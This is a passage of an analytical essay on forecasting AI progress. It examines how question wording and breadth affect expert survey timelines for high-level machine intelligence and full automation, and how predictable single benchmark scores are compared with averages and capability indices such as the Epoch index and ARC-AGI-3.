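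Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. When asked when a computer would be able to compose a song good enough for the US top forty, they gave a median of ten years for an even chance. When asked for the chance within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%, although the first answer implies 50%. Levermore compared ten milestones in this way. Researchers were more pessimistic when asked for a probability in five of them, more optimistic in two, and gave matching answers in three. The survey's designers describe the effect as consistent across most questions, but Levermore disagrees for the narrow tasks.

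Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then combines the curves. Both steps require judgment. The 2016 survey team averaged everyone's curves.

The published dates can therefore differ a good deal from the medians that Levermore scored:

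| Task | Median answer to the year question | Published date, both forms combined |
|---|---|---|
| Sort very long lists | 5 years | 6.2 years |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 years | 7.2 years |
| Transcribe speech | 10 years | 7.8 years |
| Beat the best Go players after human amounts of practice | 8.5 years | 17.6 years |

For Go, the published date is more than twice as far away. This is partly because of the form of the question and partly because an average, unlike a median, is affected by how extreme the outlying answers are. Scoring the published dates would test a somewhat different forecast, although the respondents and the tasks are the same.

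The two forms of the question should also have different Brier scores when the ten years are up. Suppose a group of tasks all resemble the hit song, with forecasts of 50% from the year question and 27.5% from the probability question. The 50% forecasts score 0.25 whatever happens. The 27.5% forecasts score 0.08 on each task that isn't feasible by then and 0.53 on each one that is. The year question therefore gets the lower, and so better, average score only if more than about 39% of the tasks turn out to be feasible.

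### How the dates moved

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports on a 2019 survey that resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Forecast dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. Asking the same people again is useful because a change in their answers can't come from a change in who took part, but this group was small.

Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with the same 32 tasks, some with minor edits to their descriptions, and kept any that labs might already have achieved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the two later rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the release of GPT-4, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. On average, the date by which respondents gave a task an even chance of being achieved moved one year earlier. Since a year had also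 passed, the wait until that date shrank by about two years.

The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, but the changes for individual tasks had a standard deviation of two years. Some of that spread is noise from asking different people, and some may reflect real news about particular tasks. A forecaster who knew only the average change could not have inferred whether any one date had moved earlier or later.

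Forecasts for individual tasks moved in different directions between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast for routinely proving publishable new theorems moved earlier, from about 2060 to about 2045, while the one for working out the physical laws of a virtual world by exploring it moved later, from about 2031 to 2035. The 2016 forecast for producing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular artist's own work was 2027, and it changed little, with the 2023 respondents giving an even chance or better by 2028. The 2016 forecast for laundry was early 2022. That date had passed when the 2023 respondents answered, and they still placed the task within the next ten years.

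Once the forecast date for a task like folding laundry has passed without the task being achieved, respondents have to give a later date, unless they decide that a lab could already do it. This partly hides how optimistic people have become. A respondent who thinks progress has sped up everywhere may still give a later date for folding laundry than someone did in 2016.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the next round, which the team carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Among its 1,580 respondents, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. That shift is a poor guide to the narrow tasks, because in the previous round the same date moved thirteen years earlier while the average milestone moved only one year earlier.

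### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

Respondents answered the 2016 survey between May 3 and June 28, so their ten-year forecasts came due in May and June 2026. These are the survey's best forecasts for testing the probability question, because respondents had to give a probability for exactly ten years and a judge doesn't need to interpolate between dates.

Grace and colleagues reported in 2017 that, on the combined forecasts, 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. This count differs from the expected number of successes, because several of the 20 tasks were close to 50% and some of the other twelve were not far below it. Straight lines through the year answers give an expected total of about 18. Answers to the probability question would probably give a lower total, if the hit song task is typical.

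The definition of "feasible" delays the final score. Under the rule used for the 2023 scoring, a task that a lab first achieves in spring 2027 counts as having been feasible in spring 2026. In October 2026 a judge can mark a task as feasible if a lab has publicly done it, but she can't mark any of the others as a miss until the middle of 2027.

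## All tasks and all jobs: when the class is everything

The milestones in the 2016 survey were narrow tasks. The same team also asked AI researchers about the broadest class, everything people do for work, and worded the question in two ways. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Others gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

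In the 2023 round, the instructions for both the all-tasks and all-jobs questions said to think of "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The two questions still produced dates decades apart, which suggests that breadth alone doesn't make forecasting easier. If it did, these answers should be among the most reliable in the survey.

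| Survey round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The 2016 dates come from waits of 45 and 122 years. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's report on the round published in September 2026. That round had a response rate of about 10%. The survey team thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the team finds respondents.

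The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer. In proportion it has grown in every round.

Both forecasts have also been unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13 years earlier. The FAOL date moved more partly because it was further away. The expected wait shrank by a little over a third for both. But the 2022 and 2023 FAOL dates are too far apart for both to be good forecasts.

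### Whether the gap is real

Different people answered the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL), but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap has also appeared in all four rounds. The HLMI date from 2016 wasn't peculiar to one sample, since a separate 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which used almost the same HLMI question, got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

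The answers also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability, as they did for the milestones. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. But the team used both forms for both questions and weighted them equally, so this can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

How the team combines the answers may matter more. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A plain average of the two published forecasts would be under 75% in 2103 even if HLMI were certain by then, because the FAOL forecast is still below 50% in that year. His method evidently gives less weight to people who expect very late dates, who probably account for some of the distance to 2116. Pooling makes sense only if HLMI and FAOL are the same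 event, because otherwise the pooled dates describe neither.

### One job that comes later than everything

Most people would describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It might come slightly earlier, because the FAOL wording allows a separate machine for each occupation and doesn't cover tasks that belong to no occupation.

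The conflict is already visible with a single job. In 2016 the team also asked when particular occupations would become fully automatable. These are the waits for an even chance, by the region where respondents had been undergraduates:

| Forecast | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 19 years | 20 years | 10 years |
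| Surgeon | 46 years | 41 years | 31 years |
| AI researcher | 80 years | 124 years | 109 years |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 131 years | 169 years | 104 years |

Respondents from North America gave 74 years for HLMI, and those from Asia gave 30. Both groups therefore expected machines to do every task decades before they could do the job of an AI researcher, which consists of tasks. That order is impossible if the words mean the same thing in both questions. Respondents from Asia also expected machines to be able to do all occupations five years before they could do the job of an AI researcher, although a difference that small in one subgroup could come from fitting curves to the answers.

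The 2023 milestones contain a milder conflict. Respondents put the solution of long-standing open problems in mathematics 27 years away and HLMI only 24. The two forecasts can be reconciled, because human workers haven't solved those problems either, and machines could outdo every living mathematician without solving them. That explanation doesn't apply to the AI researcher's job, which people do every day.

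### Depending on the slowest member

A forecast that every task in a class will be done can't come true until the slowest one is done, as the example of twenty tasks showed. To estimate when that will happen, a forecaster has to search the whole class for the hardest task, which the forecast doesn't identify.

Someone answering the HLMI question may well skip the search. She might think of a few typical tasks, estimate when machines will be good at tasks like them, and give a date that applies to most tasks rather than all.

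The FAOL question made it harder to overlook occupations that are difficult to automate. In 2023, respondents first gave dates for the same four occupations, then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. They gave a date for all occupations only after that.

The largest group of suggestions, 91, fell under computer and mathematical jobs. There were 77 in the sciences, 56 in health care, 49 in management, and 39 in arts, entertainment, sports and media. AI researchers may know better than anyone how hard their own work is to automate, or they may overestimate the difficulty, as people in many jobs probably would.

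A forecast about all occupations depends mostly on the slowest one or two. The several hundred others add little information once they are all expected to come earlier, so they can't offset a wrong date for the slowest. The forecast therefore has the same weakness as one about a single named task, and the forecaster also has to work out which occupation will be slowest.

### Readings that would make both dates sensible

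Many respondents may have estimated when employers will stop using people, despite the instruction about feasibility. Grace and colleagues list this among the possible explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misreads the question in the same way, describing the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment." If specialists writing about the survey can make that mistake, researchers hurrying through the questionnaire can too.

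In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi similarly suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect someone to keep doing some work. One protected profession is enough to delay the date in an "all" forecast indefinitely. This would make a gap of any size coherent, but the explanation is again about adoption.

Expected disasters might also explain the gap between the two forecasts. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific work continues without major disruption, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The 2023 figures make it unlikely that this is the main reason. Respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and linear interpolation puts it at about 30% by 2037. For disruption to account for the difference, respondents would have to give it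 a two-in-three chance of preventing FAOL by 2037. If the disruption were permanent, FAOL could then never have more than a one-in-three chance, yet respondents gave it 50% by 2116, so they would have to expect a disaster that is temporary as well as very likely and soon.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Robots do lag behind, and respondents in 2023 expected it to take 17 years before machines could wire a new house. But most of the occupations they expected to be automated last are done largely at a desk. AI research is also desk work, and they expected it to be automated far later than truck driving.

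Grace has also suggested that the word "task" may make people think of something brief. A person might believe that machines will soon write any given email or function better than a programmer, but still doubt that they could run a software project for two years. This fits the late date for AI researchers better than the physical explanation does.

It is less obvious that the belief is consistent. A machine that is better than a person at every step of a job is also better at the whole job, unless people notice and repair their mistakes along the way and the machine doesn't. Suppose a job has fifty steps. A machine that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish without a mistake only 36% of the time, but a person who gets each step right 97% of the time will do so only 22% of the time. Accumulated errors alone are therefore not a good reason to expect jobs to come much later than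 tasks. Noticing mistakes, deciding what to do next and remembering what a client wanted last month are also tasks, and HLMI, read strictly, includes them. A respondent who was picturing short, separate tasks probably left them out.

### What naming the jobs may have done

Two findings from psychology seem relevant because both concern how adding detail to an event's description affects the probability people assign to it.

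Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the better-known study in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break, whatever its cause. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is that the invasion makes the break seem plausible, and people judge how good the story is.

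The survey answers have the same logical flaw, since respondents in 2016 thought machines were more likely to be able to do every task by 2061 than to do one job made up of tasks. But the explanation doesn't carry over easily, because the concrete version seemed likelier in the diplomatic example but got the later date in the survey, where it mentioned surgeons and salespeople. The fallacy could explain the gap only if respondents found HLMI the more convincing story, perhaps one in which a single breakthrough makes a machine good at everything. That is possible, but the survey didn't test it.

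Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, from 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems more likely when it lists what it includes. For example, people who judged the chances of death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave a higher total than people who judged natural causes as a whole. The list reminded them of possibilities that the general phrase had not brought to mind.

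Support theory would predict that listing occupations lowers the estimated chance of full automation and makes its predicted date later, which is what the survey found. FAOL requires machines to be able to do every job, so each occupation listed, such as surgeon or AI researcher, is another way for it to fail. Natural death is different because any one cause is enough, so listing more causes shows more ways it could happen. Applying that example to FAOL without accounting for this difference would also predict the wrong direction, with full automation seeming more likely and its date closer.

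The theory also allows a rough check on the size of the effect. It treats the judged probability of an event as the support for it divided by the total support for and against it. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, so support for success and failure was equal. Linear interpolation between 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116 gives FAOL about a 15% chance by 2047. Support for failure would then have to be 85/15, or nearly six times the support for success. The list of four named jobs and one of the respondent's own choosing probably contributed, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for the whole difference.

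The list also doesn't explain why the date forecast for AI researchers alone was so late. Because that question covered a single occupation, it had no list of ways to fail. Explaining the late date seems to require the different readings of "task" and "occupation".

A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. The team could divide respondents into four groups, ask two about tasks and two about occupations, and have one group in each pair consider particular examples first. If examples moved the dates for tasks as much as for occupations, the list would be the main cause. If the gap remained without any examples, the main cause would be the difference in wording. The published answers can't distinguish the two because in 2023 the occupation question always came with examples and the HLMI question never had such a list before it. thezvi also wanted clarifying questions, and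 asking respondents whether they expected a law or a custom to keep people in some jobs would test the adoption reading.

### Asking about a share instead

Other surveys have asked about less than the whole class, so that the forecast doesn't depend on the last task or job to be automated. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI less strictly, as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The respondents, from four groups of experts, gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of HLMI.

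Grace and colleagues expected an easier definition to produce earlier dates, and 2040 is earlier than their own 2061, but the comparison isn't clean. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom could choose any year up to 5000, and the reported median ignores how extreme the late answers are. The mean of the same answers was 2081, twenty years later than the stricter HLMI date. The choice between median and mean made a bigger difference than the choice between "most" and "every" appears to have made.

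Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in their 2019 survey, defined the class by a share, such as 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The table shows how this changes the median wait in the example of twenty tasks, first with every task at a 4% yearly rate and then with one task slowed to 0.5%.

| Forecast | Twenty equal tasks | One much slower task |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of the 20 (90%) | 51 years | 58 years |
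| All 20 | 84 years | 149 years |

A forecaster who had overlooked the slow task would be wrong by about seven years on the 90% forecast and by 65 on the "all" forecast. For the 90% forecast, she doesn't need to know which two tasks will be left over, or to settle whether machines could ever replace a choreographer, for example.

The exact share still matters a great deal. On a long list of tasks with the same 4% rate, the expected share reaches 90% after 58 years and 99% after 115, so going from 90% to 99% takes about as long as reaching 90%. "Almost all tasks" could mean either figure, so two respondents who agree about progress could give dates nearly sixty years apart.

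The share of tasks that machines can do also doesn't determine the share of jobs they can do. Suppose every occupation has ten tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks. If the remaining tasks are concentrated in a tenth of the occupations, machines can fully do the other 90% of occupations. If the remaining tasks are scattered at random, machines can fully do about 35%, since 0.9^10 is 0.35. If each occupation has exactly one task that machines can't do, they can't fully do any. A respondent who answered the HLMI question as if it said "nearly every task" could therefore give a date in the 2040s and, without contradiction, expect full automation in the next century.

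Somebody also has to decide how to count tasks. "Ninety percent of tasks" could mean 90% of the entries on a list, of the hours people work, or of the wages they earn. A judge would need the list and the weights before the forecast starts.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, start from such a list. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could attempt from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations, and had experienced workers evaluate models' work over 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

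A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At 60%, a model has 1.5 successes for each failure, and at 70% it has 2.33. If that ratio keeps growing at the same pace, it reaches about 11 at the start of 2030, a success rate of about 92%. The forecast extends a measured score over a few years, as the chess rating forecasts did, and it doesn't depend on any single task.

Mertens and colleagues also looked at whether models improve suddenly on small groups of tasks or gradually on many at once, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. This makes the average easier to forecast, because few tasks jump ahead of the trend. But it also suggests that improvements across tasks have shared causes, so if progress slowed, it would probably slow on most of the tasks.

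Even a 97% success rate in 2030 would be weak evidence of HLMI or FAOL. It could mean that models always succeed at 97% of the tasks, or that they fail at each task 3% of the time. The workers judged whether the result was minimally sufficient, whereas HLMI requires machines to do better than people and more cheaply. The list also leaves out all tasks that aren't text-based, such as wiring a new house.

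## Language-model benchmarks: single tests against averages

Developers score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They test the same models on dozens of benchmarks, so the scores come closer than any of the earlier cases to measuring the effect of breadth directly. A forecaster can use the same data to predict one score or the average of many over the same period, and she doesn't need a panel to decide whether an invention was "partially realized".

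### From small models to large ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to predict how well it will perform before they train it. They first train several small models and look for a pattern that should also hold for a large one. The most regular pattern is in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, more training data and larger models.

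Scores on a particular benchmark are less regular, so forecasters typically predict them in two steps, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains. They first use the training budget to predict an intermediate measure, such as the average log-probability the model gives to correct answers, and then use that measure to predict the score.

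Suppose three small models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, have average log-probabilities of −2.0, −1.7 and −1.4. Extending this straight line gives −1.1 for the next model. If the three models scored 30%, 38% and 46% on the benchmark, each gain of 0.3 in log-probability came with a gain of eight percentage points, so the next model should score about 54%. The same 2025 paper proposes skipping log-probability and predicting the score directly from training computation.

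Both methods assume that the relation between budget and score stays the same for larger models. That assumption fails if a task has a structural break, where large models follow a different curve from small ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes such breaks.

Models with similar training budgets also differ widely on the same benchmark, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The paper therefore estimates the score a given budget makes attainable, which is close to estimating what is feasible. For a budget of 10^24 calculations, these estimates range from 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

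### How often single tests follow a pattern

Lourie and colleagues reexamined results from a study by Gadre and colleagues, who trained models of different sizes and scored them on 46 tasks. If the usual method worked, each score would be roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss. This was true of only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

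Small choices by the researchers could also change the trend. On a conversational question-answering task, one collection of training text looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and showed three whose trends differed between the studies. On one of these, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other.

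The 39% figure probably understates how many tasks a forecaster could predict, because a task that follows a regular S-shaped curve still counts as irregular by this standard. An S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning but easier once the score has started to rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the score histories of public models. The network's predictions for 66 tasks missed by an average of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. The size of the errors depends on how far ahead the network predicts, so a forecaster shouldn't expect errors that small for a model two years away.

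Lourie and colleagues did not report how predictable the average of the 46 tasks was. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies, including one by Gadre and colleagues, that found averages more predictable than many single scores. Its own experiments are less clear. The researchers trained models of three sizes with different batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes between adjustments) and expected results to get steadily worse on either side of the best batch size. Average accuracy over eight tasks did not always follow that pattern. Replacing accuracy with a measure of how well the model predicts the text of the answers helped more than averaging did. With that measure, the middle-sized model showed the expected pattern on one task but not on the eight-task average.

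### Averaging 134 tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, comes closest to varying breadth while keeping everything else the same. It contains 134 long tasks, such as reworking a large program, writing a proof that a computer can check, or learning to play a complicated game. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and the researchers tracked the best score each had reached so far. The forecast is therefore about progress over hours of work rather than progress from larger models, but the problem is still to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning.

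Some tasks improved smoothly, while others stayed flat for hours and then jumped. The average of all 134 followed an S-curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time worked, *S*max is the score at which the curve levels off, *t*mid is the time when it reaches half of *S*max, and *β* controls how steeply it rises. The researchers fitted this curve to average scores, and the error fell steadily as they increased the number of tasks in the average from one to all 134. They also fitted it to the first six and a half hours and used it to predict the rest of the 12 hours. For all five models, the typical error was less than one point out of 100.

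This accuracy probably comes more from the averaging than from the S-curve formula. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 48.1 after six. The S-curve through those three scores predicts 50.4 after 12 hours, and the actual score was 51.3. But a straight line through the last two scores, plotted against the logarithm of time, predicts 52.2, which is just as close.

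Two features of the test make the averages look more predictable than they might be elsewhere. The curve tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, so it can't show the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found. Also, the error of a fitted curve mostly reflects separate accidents on different tasks. If something slows a model down on every task, the fitted curve adjusts to match, but a forecast made beforehand will miss. This may have happened to GPT-5.4. Its service became less available in the second half of the experiment, which the researchers think may partly explain why its scores departed from the forecast.

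*EdgeBench* also offers a theory of why the average is smooth when single tasks aren't. Each task consists of many small parts, and solving one makes related parts easier. Progress is slow at first because few solved parts can help, and slow again at the end because few parts are left to solve. If *x* is the share already solved, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which produces an S-curve. On a task with only a few large parts, the score will instead stay flat and then jump whenever the model solves one.

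In one task, a model had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 attempts, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Between the fourth and fifth hours, it raised its score on one component from 64 to 89, which added about seven points to the total.

According to the theory, averaging removes such jumps if they come at different times on different tasks. Averaging doesn't guarantee this particular curve, because the average can have another shape if progress speeds up at very different times on different tasks or if the tasks share a serious bottleneck.

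### Why a single score jumps

Many test problems require several correct steps in a row and give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%. If mistakes on different steps are independent, this 15-point gain per step raises the model's chance of solving the whole problem by 49 points, from 11% (0.8^10) to 60% (0.95^10).

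This also makes forecasting errors larger. A forecaster who expects 90% success per step should expect 35% success on a whole ten-step problem. If the true figure per step is 87%, the model will solve only 25% of such problems, and if it is 93%, it will solve 48%. An error of three points per step therefore becomes an error of 10 or 13 points on the test.

An average over problems of different lengths can hide these jumps. The table shows what happens on three tests, with problems of two, ten and fifty steps respectively, if the chance of a mistake on each step halves with every new generation of models.

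| Success per step | Two steps | Ten steps | Fifty steps | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 1% | 0% | 12% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 1% | 39% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 8% | 53% |
| 97.5% | 95% | 78% | 28% | 67% |
| 98.75% | 98% | 88% | 53% | 80% |

Each test has a flat stretch and a steep one, but the average rises by 13 or 14 points each generation. The average is steady because the tests become solvable at different times, not because independent errors cancel out, since all three scores depend on the same underlying skill. If all three tests had ten-step problems, the average would jump as much as any one of them. A forecaster still has to know how fast mistakes are declining. If one generation cut them to a quarter instead of a half, the average would rise by about 27 points.

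Thresholds can cause jumps in scores even on one-step questions. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice question from 10% to 35%, it will still answer wrongly as long as it assigns 40% to another option. A small further improvement makes its answer right. If many questions in a test reach that point around the same time, the score rises quickly after a long period with no visible progress.

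Scores on small tests are also noisy. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, currently has 43 problems. A model with an even chance of solving each one would typically score seven or eight percentage points above or below 50% by luck alone.

### Whether the jump is in the score or the model

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Such abilities are often said to be "unpredictable". *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tested that claim. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these sudden gains come from the way researchers score the answers. In the ten-step example, someone who gave a tenth of a point for each correct step would see the score rise gradually from 80% to 95%. If this is right, a forecaster can predict the smoother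 score and use it to work out the test result.

Lourie and colleagues accept that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but they also cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Even when a different metric does remove the jump, converting the smooth forecast back into a test score reintroduces the problem above, in which an error of three points becomes one of ten or more.

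Users also often need the whole problem solved. A program with one wrong step in ten may not run at all. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark that gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A lawyer would probably consider that fair. Partial credit helps a forecaster see how close the model is, but the lawyer wants to know when she can stop checking every citation.

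The same launch shows how much the scoring rule can change a result. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly five times out of five. Its average score on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it fails the other questions every time, or as high as 91%, if every question is equally hard for it.

### An index and a single test, forecast on the same day

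The broadest measure in regular use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. In its usual form, the expected score is

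1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a value of 150.

The best value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI describes this rise as linear, but a steady rise in capability produces an S-curve in the scores on each test. If *a* is 0.3, a model ten points below a benchmark's difficulty should score about 5%, and one ten points above it about 95%. At 14 points a year, the best models gain those 20 points in about 17 months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years.

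Scores on single tests have moved much less steadily. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, though Epoch had corrected the test's problems between those dates. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best model scored 0.37% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under similar standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

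Gains of 14 index points and 62 percentage points aren't directly comparable because the scales measure different things, but a forecaster can turn both into dates. Suppose she made both forecasts after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, using two earlier results for each. For the index, she draws a straight line through the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and the first reasoning model to hold the record. For ARC-AGI-3, she uses the launch record and GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%, which Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Here she assumes that the ratio of points gained to points missed grows at a constant rate, as it does on an S-curve.

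| | Capabilities index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in April 2026 | 161.7 | 0.43% |
| Her forecast for early September | 167.4 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra's actual score | 166 | 62.7% |
| When her line reaches the actual score | early August 2026 | early 2033 |

Her index forecast is about a month too early, and her forecast for the single test is more than six years too late. The index forecast missed by 1.4 points, while assuming no change would have missed by 4.3. On ARC-AGI-3, the trend was no more useful than assuming no change.

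This is only one pair of forecasts, and its index values are Epoch's later estimates, which a forecaster in April would not have had in exactly this form. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch changed its method to better estimate the uncertainty in its index values. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, so the forecaster's miss of 1.4 points is smaller than the uncertainty in her starting point.

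The single test became much easier to forecast once scores rose above the floor. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, scored 7.8%. If the forecaster had drawn a new line from GPT-5.5 through that score, it would have reached 62.7% on September 24, three weeks after Astra did. Alberto extended the trend by eye in July and thought models would reach the ceiling by the end of the year. A straight line through the plain percentages would have given only 13% for early September, so the forecaster also had to choose the right kind of curve. Even the better curve would have been far too low on July 24, when it would have given 13% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

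### What moved the ARC-AGI-3 score

The scoring rule makes the rise steeper. The Decoder explains that a model's score on each level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%.

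ARC Prize found that once a model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. Working out the rules takes a model from almost no credit on a game to nearly full credit, so its total score depends largely on how many games it works out.

The way the tester runs the model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model choose what notes to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At one of its lower reasoning settings, it scored 17.5% with the standard software. A forecast that "an AI will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026" would have been right or wrong depending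 on which software was used, which the forecast didn't specify.

The same dispute had already come up over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changes to how the model retained its reasoning and handled long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the improved score as 38.3%, nearly five times the official 7.8%, so the tripling in OpenAI's title probably refers to a different set of games. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, and that only software built for the benchmark was unfair.

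Developers' choices may also have affected the score, as IBM's choice of *Jeopardy!* did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it used the actual ones. On Witness, a private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's earlier Fable 5, which had scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. If Anthropic did train for this kind of puzzle, a forecaster studying the general trend in April could not have seen that.

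### How much of the smoothness is built in

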